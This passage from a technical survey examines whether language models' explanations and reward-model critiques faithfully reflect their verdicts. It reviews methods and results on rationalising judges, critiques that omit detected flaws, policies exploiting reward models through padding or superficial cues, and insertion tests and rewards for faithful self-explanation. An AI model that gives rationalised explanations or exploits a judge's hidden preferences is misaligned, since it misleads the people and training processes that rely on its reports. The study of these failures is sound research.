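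The loss encourages the explainer to rely on the label by penalising it when it can predict the explanation from the input alone. In the bats example, the input is enough to show which statement is absurd and why, but the explainer has to have the label before it picks one. The label comes from another network and carries no information about how that network chose it. The final joint model writes both the label and the explanation, but it learned from examples in which only the label connected the verdict to the explanation.

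Camburu and colleagues found stock phrases in e-SNLI that make it easy to produce different text for each label. In one example, the premise is that two boys in athletic jerseys are washing their hands, and the hypothesis is that they were playing soccer. The model trained without the linking loss gave the same explanation for "neutral" and "contradiction", that the boys couldn't wash their hands while playing. With the loss, the explanation for "neutral" began "just because", and the one for "contradiction" was that boys cannot wear athletic jerseys and play soccer at the same time. The explanations now differ and follow their labels, but the one for "contradiction" is more obviously false than the one it replaced.

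### Training on the model's own labels

A label-conditioned explainer usually trains on correct labels and then has to explain the model's own labels, some of which are wrong. *Reason2Decide* (Hasan, Bashier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this mismatch for medical decisions. Its main dataset comes from a telephone health service in Alberta, Canada, where nurses take notes on a phone call and recommend one of 12 courses of action, from home care to an immediate emergency department visit. A single T5 model learns to predict the recommendation and to explain it, using a separate model call for each task.

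Training starts with explanations alone. In the second stage, the explanation loss is

L_expl = −log p(e* | x, ỹ)

where e* is the explanation in the dataset and ỹ is the label that the model has to explain. At first ỹ is always the correct label. The training procedure then gradually replaces it with the model's own prediction, until it does so for 90% of the examples. There is no separate term that compares the two outputs, and the total loss is again a weighted sum of the label loss and the explanation loss.

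The target explanation stays the same even when the model's prediction is wrong. Suppose a note describes an infant who keeps gasping for air, and the nurse recommended the emergency department, but the model predicts that the infant should see a doctor within 24 hours. The model receives its own prediction to explain, but the target explanation still says that the infant needs immediate evaluation. On such examples, the loss rewards an explanation that doesn't match the prediction. One of Hasan and colleagues' comparison models, trained with Hsieh and colleagues' method, produced exactly this combination on a test case, and they count it as a contradiction.

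Masked label regularisation pushes the explainer to follow the label, while this training pushes it away from labels that don't fit the input. The resulting mismatch between explanation and label could usefully warn the reader that the label is wrong, but Hasan and colleagues want explanations that align with the predictions.

They measured the accuracy of the recommendations and the similarity of the explanations to those in the dataset. A language model also rated, from 1 to 5, how well each explanation justified the predicted recommendation. With a T5 of 250 million parameters, their method's average F1 score across the 12 recommendations was 59.92, compared with 57.10 for training on labels alone and at most 54.53 for Hsieh and colleagues' method. Its justification rating was 4.37, compared with 4.05 and 4.09 for two versions of Hsieh and colleagues' method.

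The better rating may have little to do with training on the model's own labels. Hsieh and colleagues' method gives the explainer no label, so supplying one could account for the difference. When Hasan and colleagues trained their model on correct labels only, F1 fell to 57.28 and the similarity of the explanations hardly changed. They do not report the justification rating for that version.

They did not test faithfulness or have people evaluate the explanations. For the full dataset, even the training explanations came from a language model, which was given the nurse's note and recommendation and asked to explain the nurse's choice. These explanations may differ from the nurse's own reasons, so the T5 learns to imitate the language model's guess at those reasons.

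### Comparing what the two outputs depend on

Unlike the losses above, an earlier one from *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2018) measures which parts of the input decided the verdict. It was built for a system that answers questions about photographs. Asked what sport a photograph shows, the system answers "surfing" and explains that the man is riding a wave on a surfboard. The system first divides the photograph into as many as 80 objects. One network uses the objects' features to answer the question, and another uses the same features, the question and the answer to write the explanation.

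A method called Grad-CAM uses gradients to estimate how much each object contributed to a particular output. Wu and Mooney apply it once to the score of the predicted answer, which gives a list of contributions g_A, and once to the log probability of the explanation, which gives g_E. Their measure of faithfulness is the cosine similarity of the two lists, and the loss is what that measure lacks to reach 1:

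S_f = cos(g_A, g_E)

L_f = 1 − S_f

In an invented example, the surfer, the wave and the sky contribute 0.8, 0.6 and 0 to the answer. If the explanation depends only on the wave, S_f is 0.6 and the loss is 0.4. If it depends only on the sky, S_f is 0 and the loss is 1. The full objective adds L_f to the usual loss on the human explanation and to a third term, which teaches the network when to take its next word from the picture and when to take it from ordinary language patterns.

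Wu and Mooney also use S_f to choose their training data. Their dataset has 29,459 questions with human explanations, and they drop any explanation whose S_f is below 0.3. They use a lower threshold early in training because the explanation network starts out random. By the end, about 30% of the human explanations depended on different objects than the answer did. They also discard explanations for questions that the system answered wrongly, because the dataset only explains correct answers. About 15,000 explanations remain. Unlike usual training, this procedure rejects a good explanation if it doesn't seem to be true of the model.

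For comparison, they trained another version on 15,000 explanations chosen at random.

| Measure | Random explanations | Filtered explanations | Filtered, with L_f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of contributions, S_f | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Match with influential objects found by LIME | 0.601 | 0.651 | 0.705 |
| Similarity to human wording (BLEU) | 24.1 | 24.7 | 25.1 |

The result in the first row is expected, because the filter and the loss optimise S_f. The second row is better evidence because it uses LIME, a separate method that hides random sets of objects, measures how the answer's score changes, and fits a simple model to estimate each object's influence. Wu and Mooney used 256 such variations for each question and checked whether the two most influential objects resembled those the explanation mentioned. The filter and the loss each raised this resemblance score by about 0.05, and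 the explanations also became slightly more like human ones.

A score of 0.705 is hard to interpret. It is based on the similarity of objects' features, so an explanation gets some credit for mentioning an object that merely looks like the influential one, and there is no score for explanations that mention random objects to compare it with. The test also covers only questions the system answered correctly.

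Still, L_f can distinguish two models that the standard loss cannot. If one network answers "surfing" because of the surfer and another because of the water, their lists g_A differ even if their answers are the same, so the same explanation can get a low loss with the first and a high loss with the second. Wu and Mooney freeze the answering network while they train the explanation network, so only the explanation can adapt. Si and colleagues later froze their fact-checking model in the same way.

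The loss has limits even when it reaches zero. It aligns the objects that influenced the writing of the explanation, not the objects that the explanation describes. A network could rely on the surfer and write about the waves, because people who explain photographs of surfers usually mention waves. The lists also cover only objects in the photograph, so they won't show if the network guesses the answer from the wording of the question. And two outputs may depend on the same surfboard, but one may use its shape and the other its colour.

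Wiegreffe and colleagues' feature importance agreement test makes a similar comparison after training. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) applies it to current language models. The paper replaces the slow Shapley values of CC-SHAP with estimates that take less compute, which extends the comparison from about 100 examples to tens of thousands. It uses the results both to measure the agreement and to improve it.

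*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and replaces the human explanation with a constructed one. It finds the input word that most influenced the model's prediction and trains the model to give that word as its explanation. For "I hate waking up early", the target would be "hate". In another format, the target is a changed sentence that should lead to a different prediction, such as "I love waking up early". The researchers measured faithfulness directly and compared the constructed explanations with the models' original ones.

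In this design, the target explanation follows the model's own verdict. If the model mislabels a sentence because of one word, the target identifies that word, whereas in *Reason2Decide* the target would support the label that the model did not choose. The constructed explanations are only as accurate as the method that finds the influential word. They are also much shorter than the explanations people write, so they lack most of what makes a free-text explanation convincing.

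## Reward models that write a critique and give a score

A *reward model* gives its verdicts to a training procedure, which uses them to change a language model called the *policy*, whereas the verdicts and explanations in the cases so far went to a reader. Developers have no formula for a good answer to an arbitrary request, so they ask people to compare pairs of responses and train the reward model to score the preferred response higher. The policy then writes new responses, and the procedure adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

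If a reward model ranks responses correctly for the wrong reason, the policy learns that wrong reason too. Suppose the better response is also the longer one in 90 of 100 pairs. A reward model that measures only length ranks 90 pairs correctly, but the policy can raise its score by padding. Training then produces more of the long, poor responses that were rare in the original pairs.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two reward models of nearly equal accuracy. On HelpSteer3, a collection of human comparisons, RRM-32B chose the preferred response in 74.7% of pairs and Qwen3-14B in 74.1%. Each was then used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score on tests of science, coding, instruction-following and general ability kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

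Both reward models write out their reasons before they choose, so they are joint models. The score or choice is the verdict, and the critique is the explanation. If critiques showed what the verdicts depend on, developers could reject a bad reward model before training a policy with it.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

An early experiment gives one reason to doubt that critiques show this. Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to criticise answers and also to judge directly whether an answer had flaws. People found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read the critiques, according to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022). But a model that recognises a bad summary may still fail to say what is wrong with it.

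To measure this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write several answers and compared two ways of choosing one. D is the quality of the answer the model picks by judging the answers directly. C is the quality of the answer with the least severe critique. If D is higher than C, the direct judgement reflects something that the critiques leave out. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not put into critiques.

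On three simple tasks (addition, alphabetical sorting and a set of reading questions), C was higher than D. The researchers explain that C had an advantage because a human check removed invalid critiques, while D relied on a trained judge that made mistakes. They suggest a fairer version of C in which the model also rates how helpful its own critique is. Since the human check favours C, when D is higher than C, the gap probably understates how much the critiques omit.

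### A critique and a score from one network

A standard reward model is a language model whose output layer has been replaced by one that produces a single number, so it can't write reasons for its score. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner and colleagues (2024) had the model write a critique of the response and then use the critique to predict the score. This raised accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs, above that of standard reward models by 4.65 percentage points for a model with 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points for one with 70 billion.

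These gains don't show whether the score depends on the critique's content. Training on critiques might improve the network's internal features, as training on explanations did for some of the T5 models, or the network might benefit from more computation before it gives the score.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, tested this by changing the critique. Their reward model judges responses to questions about images and videos. It has one output layer that writes a critique, c, of a response, y, to a query, x, and another that reads all three and outputs a score, r. The two losses are

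ℓ_critique = −Σ_t log p(c_t | c_1, …, c_(t−1), x, y)

ℓ_score = −log σ(r(x, y_w, c_w) − r(x, y_l, c_l))

where y_w is the response people preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred response scores two points higher, ℓ_score is 0.13, and if it scores two points lower, ℓ_score is 2.13. Training minimises the sum of the two losses. To protect the scoring layer from poor critiques early in training, ℓ_score uses the critiques in the dataset, so the model scores its own critiques only in use.

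The annotators' notes were accurate but short, and GPT-4o expanded them into fuller critiques. Zhang and colleagues then compared four versions on 170 pairs of responses. The last column gives the number of questions for which the model ranked every pair correctly.

| Critique that the scoring layer receives | Pairs ranked correctly | Questions with every pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 50% |
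| The model's own, learned from the short notes | 79% | 57% |
| The model's own, learned from the expanded notes | 85% | 67% |
| The human annotation | 93% | 87% |

(The model without critiques averages 55% over the five categories of question in the last column, so the overall figure of 50% may be too low and the gain from critiques too large.)

The last two rows come from the same trained network, which shows that its scores depend on the critique, though not necessarily on the reasons in it. The annotators who wrote the notes also ranked the responses, and their ranking is the correct answer in this test. A note that calls a response wrong therefore reveals the ranking, which is label leakage. The scoring layer was also trained on these annotations, so it could have learned to score a response by how favourable its critique sounds.

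The dependence also varies by subject. For safety questions, the human annotation raised the share of correct pairs only from 66% to 69%. Averaging the scores from several critiques of the same response lowered accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to occasional inaccurate critiques. This is another sign that the score follows the critique. A stricter test would replace a true criticism with an equally severe false one about the same response. If the score stayed the same, it would depend on the critique's severity rather than its content.

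### Matching a judge's reasons to people's

Many newer reward models write their reasons and then the verdict as ordinary text, without a scoring layer. Researchers often call them judges. Their training usually rewards only the verdict. For instance, *Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to solve mathematical problems and, after each step, to write a short justification and a score of 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect). The reward for critiques depends on whether the last score is right about the final answer. Reinforcement learning with this and other rewards, including one for correct final answers, raised the share of wrong answers that the model recognised from 11.4% to 42.6%, but none of the rewards checks whether the justifications support the scores.

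Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared judges' reasons with people's. They took 250 comparisons from each of HelpSteer3's four domains and had GPT-5 split the annotators' comments into separate points, leaving out vague ones. They kept only comparisons with three to seven points. Each judge had to list five reasons, in order of importance, before its verdict. Another language model then gave every pairing of a human reason i with a judge's reason j a score, s_ij, from 0 for no match to 1 for a full match. The total for a comparison is

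S_total = max Σ s_ij

where the maximum is over all ways of pairing the reasons that use each reason at most once. One broad remark therefore can't count as a match for several human reasons. *Rationale consistency* is S_total divided by the number of human reasons, averaged over the comparisons.

In one comparison, the user asks for advertisements for something called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The annotators preferred response B. They noted that response A never names the product, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit, and that B leaves out the required idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B. o3's reasons included three of the annotators' four points, while o3-mini gave none of them and praised B for its emoji, its clear labels and its heading "Under 100 Characters".

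Among 19 language models, the highest rationale consistency was only about 0.4. o3 and o3-mini chose the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower. The measure seems stable, since two matching models gave almost identical results.

Wang and colleagues conclude from the advertising example that o3-mini relied on superficial cues and did not check the length limit. This assumes that its stated reasons are faithful, in which case it scored zero for an honest account of a poor decision. But o3-mini may have checked the length and not mentioned it. The researchers call being right for the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that usually describes a model that behaves well in training to conceal other goals. Their measure compares two texts, so it cannot reveal concealed goals or even the actual reasons for a verdict.

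Lai and colleagues instead measure *spurious correctness*, the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose reasons miss the deciding factors. Gemini 3 Pro identifies these factors from a reference explanation and checks whether the judge's reasons cover them.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 11.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
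| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 12.5% | 5.1% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| RRM-32B | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |

RRM-32B, whose policy collapsed, has a much higher rate than Qwen3-14B on all three datasets. In this case, there was a warning sign in the written reasons but not in the accuracy.

The figures for the best judges are harder to interpret, because Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations. For HelpSteer3 it merged the annotators' comments. The other two datasets contain only labels, so it wrote reasons for people's choices, and nobody knows whether those people had the same reasons. Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest rate in every column, yet it predicted people's choices on PPE-Preference less accurately than GPT-5 or Claude. A judge may get a low rate partly because it argues like Gemini. Lai and colleagues reply that strong models from other companies also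 have low rates, which they take as evidence that the right reasons are mostly objective. They also checked Gemini's decisions against human annotators.

The two measures differ widely on how often judges reach the right verdict for reasons other than the reference ones. A judge that names the decisive flaw but omits three lesser ones could pass Lai and colleagues' test and score only 0.25 for rationale consistency. Any overall rate therefore depends on how many of the reference reasons a judge must state.

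### Rewarding the right reasons

Both groups found that rewarding only the verdict can make a judge's reasons worse. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.76% to 61.97%. Each group then added a reward for the reasons.

| Measure | Before training | Reward for verdict only | Reward for verdict and reasons |
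|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
| Wang and colleagues: rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
| Lai and colleagues, 14B judge: spurious correctness, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| Lai and colleagues, 14B judge: spurious correctness, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 29.0% | 14.6% |

The decline isn't universal. When Lai and colleagues trained their smaller judge with the verdict reward, its spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 fell slightly, from 45.8% to 44.6%. On creative writing, which was outside the training data, the judge trained with Wang and colleagues' reward was only slightly closer to people's reasons than it had been before any training.

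Wang and colleagues multiply two rewards, R = R_rationale × R_outcome. The second factor is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. The first is average precision, a measure from information retrieval:

R_rationale = Σ_k P@k × I(k) / (number of human reasons)

Here I(k) is 1 if the judge's reason number k matches a human one and 0 if it doesn't, and P@k is the share of the first k reasons that match. Suppose there are four human reasons and the judge matches two. If the matches are its first and third reasons, it scores (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If they are its fourth and fifth, it scores (1/4 + 2/5)/4 = 0.16. The judge therefore scores higher by putting the reasons people gave at the top of its list.

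Lai and colleagues give a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct and another language model accepts the reasons, and 0 otherwise.

Both methods need reference reasons for every training pair, which are expensive if people write them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, had human critiques for only 12,000 of their 60,000 pairs. They used these to train a generator that lists the points a good critique of any new pair should cover. A second network then marks each point as matched (m of them), missing (u) or misstated (e), and the critique's quality is

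q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

If three points match, one is missing and one is misstated, q is 6/9 = 0.67. A correct verdict earns 1 + λq, where λ sets the weight of the reasons, and a wrong one earns 0. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses a similar score, based on how many of a critique's points match those in human critiques and how many of the human points it covers.

| Judge's output | Wang and colleagues | Lai and colleagues | EnGRICH |
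|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict, all the right reasons | 1 | 1 | 1 + λ |
| Correct verdict, none of the right reasons | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong verdict, all the right reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 |

EnGRICH rewards a correct verdict without the right reasons, but less than a well-argued one. The other two give such a verdict no more reward than an incorrect one.

### Whether the judges and their policies improve

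The case for these rewards is that a judge held to the right reasons should make better decisions on new inputs. Wang and colleagues tested this by training judges with both rewards under the same procedure. On RM-Bench, which includes tests of bias towards style, accuracy rose from 83.6% to 86.7% for a 14-billion-parameter judge and from 84.9% to 87.1% for a 30-billion-parameter judge. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult knowledge and reasoning questions, it rose from 70.0% to 79.1% for the smaller judge and from 75.7% to 82.0% for the larger. Learning to write better reasons would not have raised accuracy if the judges' decisions had stayed the same.

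EnGRICH's judges also improved. With the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, accuracy averaged 70.3% over seven benchmarks, compared with 67.4% when training rewarded only correct verdicts. However, the human critiques may not explain the gain. The generator of points continues to learn while the judge trains, and on pairs without human critiques it is rewarded when its points rank critiques with correct verdicts above those with wrong ones. When Li and colleagues froze the generator after it had learned from the human critiques, the judge averaged only 66.7%, slightly below the judge rewarded for verdicts alone. The useful points may therefore be those that predict the label, whether or not people would have given them as reasons.

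Li and colleagues also reran Wang and colleagues' method. It averaged 66.6%, again slightly below the 67.4% from rewarding verdicts alone. But the method needs human reasons, so it could use only a fifth of the training pairs. Such a close result with so little data suggests that the reasons added information.

Training a policy tests a judge harder than a fixed benchmark does, because training reinforces whatever raises the policy's score. If the judge has a hidden preference for headings, the policy is likely to learn to add them. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a policy trained with the judge rewarded for its reasons scored 69.08% on creative writing, compared with 62.00% for one whose judge had learned from verdicts alone. On difficult general requests the scores were 21.22% and 19.10%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

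Lai and colleagues trained policies with two sizes of judge and averaged eight tests. The untrained policy scored 53.9.

| Judge | Untrained judge | Reward for verdict only | Reward for verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 58.1 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| 14 billion parameters | 59.1 | 59.4 | 61.7 |

The policies improved most on open-ended conversation. The original policy scored 67.6 on AIME25, a mathematics competition with definite answers. RLHF with the 8-billion-parameter judge lowered this to 58.3 when the judge had learned from verdicts alone and to 64.2 when it had also learned from reasons. EnGRICH's judge, by contrast, raised a policy's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 84.84% to 87.06%, while a judge trained on verdicts alone lowered it to 83.73%.

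Lai and colleagues also correlated the policies' average performance with two properties of their judges. The correlation was between 0.92 and 0.96, depending on the dataset, for the share of verdicts that were correct and had the right reasons, but between 0.22 and 0.38 for accuracy alone. These figures come from a handful of judges, several of them trained with the reward under study. The judges' accuracy on HelpSteer3 also ranged only from about 73% to 76%, which leaves little variation to correlate with performance. The comparisons that change only the reward are better evidence that rewarding reasons helps.

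### A judge that recites the right reasons

Better verdicts do not guarantee that each critique states what produced its verdict, because all the rewards above depend only on the verdict and the text of the critique. Two judges of the advertisements for Tips might both choose B, one because A breaks the character limit and the other because of B's heading. The second judge might then list the faults in A that annotators usually mention. If the first judge writes the same list, both earn the same reward, although the second judge's critique is a rationalisation.

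Reciting reasons takes more work here than filling in a template did for the e-SNLI models. To say correctly that A exceeds the limit, the second judge has to determine that it does. The network then contains that fact, and because these judges write their reasons before their verdicts, so does the text they continue from. The verdict can easily use the fact, but doesn't have to. Devasier's fact-checking model, for example, settled on its verdicts before writing most of the justification.

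When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that were inconsistent with its own reasoning. It had learned to write the reasons people give but not to base its verdicts on them. Multiplying the reward for the reasons by the reward for the verdict discourages such mismatches, because the correct verdict and the human reasons usually favour the same response. But the judge could still base its verdict on something other than the reasons it writes, like the invented model that relied on the word "outdoors".

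These rewards can also penalise a faithful critique. If the second judge's critique gave B's heading as the reason for choosing B, the judge would lose the reward for its reasons. It could regain that reward either by deciding differently or by leaving the heading out of its critique. After training with Wang and colleagues' combined reward, one-sided praise fell to 0.05% of the reasons. The judge may have stopped choosing a winner first and praising it afterwards, or it may still do this but write critiques that don't show it. The improvement on RM-Bench and JudgeBench suggests that its decisions changed, but doesn't show by how much or in which cases.

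Under all three rewards, a judge that chooses the worse response earns zero whether its critique reveals the actual cause of that choice, argues persuasively for it, or supports the other response. Yet developers most need to know the cause of a verdict when it is wrong, because a policy will exploit such errors.

To find out whether a score depends on the stated reasons, a tester would have to change the responses, for example by giving both advertisements the same heading, and see whether the verdict changes. This measurement can also serve as a reward. If the second judge switched to A, that would show that its list of A's faults was a rationalisation, even though every fault was real.

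## Testing and training a model to mention what changed its verdict

If adding one word to an input changes the verdict, the word *influenced* the verdict, and a tester can check whether the explanation *mentions* it. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) tested T5 models this way on the e-SNLI, CoS-E and ComVE datasets.

### Inserting a word that flips the verdict

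In one e-SNLI pair, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. When the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit", the model switched to "contradiction", which is correct because the suit is black. But it explained the new verdict by saying "A man is not a tall person", which is false and doesn't mention the colour, the only thing that had changed. An explanation fails the test if the insertion changes the verdict and the new explanation contains none of the inserted words.

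Atanasova and colleagues searched for such insertions in two ways. One put a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb. The other used a second T5, trained to fill gaps in an input so that the text fitted a given label. They gave it a label other than the model's verdict, and it generated words that might lead the model to that label. Each method tried four candidates at each of four positions, so the model classified up to 32 altered versions of each input.

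They applied the test to the four arrangements that Hase and colleagues had compared. The table gives the share of all test inputs for which the search flipped the verdict, then the share for which it flipped the verdict and the explanation didn't mention what changed it.

| Arrangement | e-SNLI | CoS-E | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, input-only | 65.0% / 34.6% | 59.9% / 51.1% | 61.1% / 48.2% |
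| Joint, label-conditioned | 63.8% / 31.1% | 56.8% / 48.6% | 58.1% / 42.9% |
| Serial, input-only | 61.2% / 35.6% | 67.5% / 59.0% | 62.9% / 48.7% |
| Serial, label-conditioned | 67.3% / 37.0% | 63.6% / 52.0% | 61.8% / 51.9% |

When a verdict flipped, the explanation left out the inserted word about half the time on e-SNLI and between 74% and 88% of the time on the other two datasets. The joint models failed on slightly fewer inputs than the serial ones in every comparison, partly because their verdicts flipped less often. Atanasova and colleagues conclude that no arrangement is consistently more faithful. The serial label-conditioned arrangement failed most often on e-SNLI and ComVE, even though its explanations had helped Hase and colleagues' simulator most, so explanations can help a reader predict verdicts while omitting what changed them.

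These figures show how often a search succeeded, so they don't estimate how many ordinary explanations are unfaithful. Testing more candidates would have found more failures. One of the researchers also checked 800 cases by hand for explanations that paraphrased the inserted words and found none.

An inserted word might also change the verdict indirectly, by making the model rely more on other words. Atanasova and colleagues assume that this is rare and that the explanation should mention the insertion anyway. But it's sometimes hard to say what a faithful explanation would look like. For a premise about two women at a bar and the hypothesis "Three women are at a bar", the model correctly answered "contradiction". With "together" added to the hypothesis, it answered "entailment" and explained that "Two women are three women." "Together" doesn't justify that verdict, but the model may have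 learned it as a cue for entailment, in which case a faithful explanation would have to report the cue.

### Rebuilding the input from the stated reasons

Their other test checks whether the reasons in an explanation are enough to produce the same verdict. Most e-SNLI explanations follow stock templates, which the researchers used to turn the stated reasons into new pairs. The model judged one pair neutral and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The new pair had the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat". If the stated reason had been sufficient, the model should have answered "neutral" again. It answered "entailment" and explained that the first sentence rephrases the second.

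Only 39% to 45% of the e-SNLI inputs could be rebuilt, because both parts of the template had to be full sentences. The verdict changed for 17% to 24% of the rebuilt pairs, depending on the arrangement. On ComVE, the explanation replaced the statement that the model had judged sensible. The verdict should have stayed the same, but it changed for 36.9% and 40.3% of inputs with the two joint models and for 22.7% and 28.5% with the two serial ones.

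The joint models did clearly worse here, perhaps because the verdict network in a serial arrangement has learned to read explanations, so the new inputs are closer to what it was trained on. Some of the new inputs also have no right answer. One paired the statement that somebody put ointment on an injured knee with the statement that ointment is not used to scrape a knee. Neither is nonsense, so it means little that the model changed its choice.

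Parcalabescu and Frank would call both methods self-consistency tests, since they compare only a model's outputs. However, the insertion test establishes one cause of the verdict by experiment, which comparing the verdict and explanation on a single input cannot do.

### A model that mentions everything

A model could pass the insertion test every time by repeating its whole input as the explanation. Siegel, Heess and colleagues raised this objection in *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) and argued that explanations are informative only if they mention influential words more often than other words. They also objected to treating influence as all or nothing. A word that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% can flip the verdict, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% may not, despite its far larger effect.

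Their Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) therefore includes insertions that don't flip the verdict. It measures the influence of each insertion by

½ Σ_y |P(y) − Q(y)|

where P and Q are the model's probabilities for each label y before and after the insertion. The score is the correlation between this number and whether the explanation mentions the word. Siegel and colleagues tested Llama-2 models, which they prompted with 20 human explanations as examples. The table gives the results for the largest one, with 70 billion parameters, when it explained its verdict after giving it.

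| Dataset | Flips without a mention (original test) | Correlation of influence and mention (CCT) |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The ECQA explanations look the most faithful by the original test, but they tend to be long and repeat much of the question, so they mention most inserted words whether or not the words mattered. Having the model explain before giving its verdict raised the correlation on ComVE to 0.238 but lowered it to 0.304 on e-SNLI and 0.038 on ECQA. By this measure, explaining first did not reliably make the explanations more faithful.

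Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) then simplified the measure in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*. Their Phi-CCT keeps the correlation but again records influence as yes or no, so it works for commercial models that don't reveal their label probabilities. Across their experiments, it accounted for 92% of the variation in the CCT, compared with 9% for the original test.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a tester makes 1,000 insertions:

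| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation doesn't mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word flips the verdict | a = 120 | b = 80 | 200 |
| Word doesn't flip it | c = 80 | d = 720 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The correlation between two yes-or-no variables is

Phi = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

which here is (86,400 − 6,400) / 160,000 = 0.5. The original test uses only the top row and finds a failure rate of 80/200, or 40%. If the model repeated its whole input, the first column would hold all 1,000 insertions. The failure rate would fall to zero, but a mention would reveal nothing about influence, and the correlation would count as zero.

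Phi-CCT has a weakness too, because it depends on how often insertions flip the verdict. In the table, the model mentions 60% of the influential words and 10% of the others. If it kept those rates but only 20 of the 1,000 insertions flipped the verdict, Phi-CCT would fall from 0.5 to 0.22. When flips are rare, mentions of words that didn't flip the verdict outnumber mentions of words that did, so the measure favours short explanations. Flips can be this rare in practice. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed the verdict of one large model, Qwen2.5-72B.

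Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed another measure, F-AUROC, which uses the two mention rates directly. They ask the model for explanations of five lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive, plot the two rates for each length, and compute the area under the resulting curve. A score of 0.5 means that mentions carry no information about influence, and a score of 1 is perfect. A model with rates of 60% and 10% at a single length would score 0.75, however rarely its verdicts flipped.

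The researchers evaluated 75 models. Within each family, larger models scored higher, and every measure rose with accuracy on the task. Yet even Qwen2.5-72B had striking failures. In one example, it gave a 99.8% probability to "neutral", meaning that the text didn't settle whether a man sweeping the ground was outdoors. When the researchers added the word "greyish" to describe a building that someone else was entering, the model gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8% and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors.

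The improvement with size may not mean that larger models report their reasoning better. Siegel and colleagues point out that if a task has one natural solution, a competent model will use it, and a model trained to sound convincing will describe it. The explanation is then accurate even if the model has no access to how it decided. Commonsense questions often have one natural solution. They consider it more important to test cases where people would disapprove of the model's real reasons, because in those cases a plausible explanation and a faithful one would differ.

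Researchers still use the original test despite these objections. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), for example, uses it to compare methods, with 20 insertions for each input.

### Turning agreement into a reward

A measure that compares influence with mention can also serve as a training signal, because researchers can compute it from the model's own behaviour without human explanations. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, did this with two language models of about 8 billion parameters, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Phi-CCT describes a whole dataset, so they replaced it with a reward for each explanation:

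r = 1 if influence and mention agree, and 0 if they don't

The model earns the reward by mentioning a word that flipped its verdict or by leaving out one that didn't.

Each insertion was either a random adjective or adverb, or somebody's opinion in favour of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A." Another language model helped choose the adjective and adverb insertions that sounded most natural. Training used e-SNLI and Social-IQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations, while ComVE and StrategyQA were held out for testing.

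A word that flips one model's verdict may have no effect on another's, so Cheah and colleagues built separate data for each model. They also made sure that half of the insertions flipped the verdict. If most had left it unchanged, the model could have earned a high reward by never mentioning any of them. With an even split, any fixed policy, such as always mentioning the insertion, earns an average reward of 0.5.

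The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each altered input, the model receives its verdict and writes 16 different explanations of it. The training procedure gives each explanation i an advantage,

A_i = (r_i − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

GRPO then adjusts the weights to make explanations with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It bases the adjustment on the difference between an explanation's reward and the rewards of other explanations of the same verdict, whereas REINFORCE, in the form used for the bird sentences, moves the weights in proportion to the reward itself.

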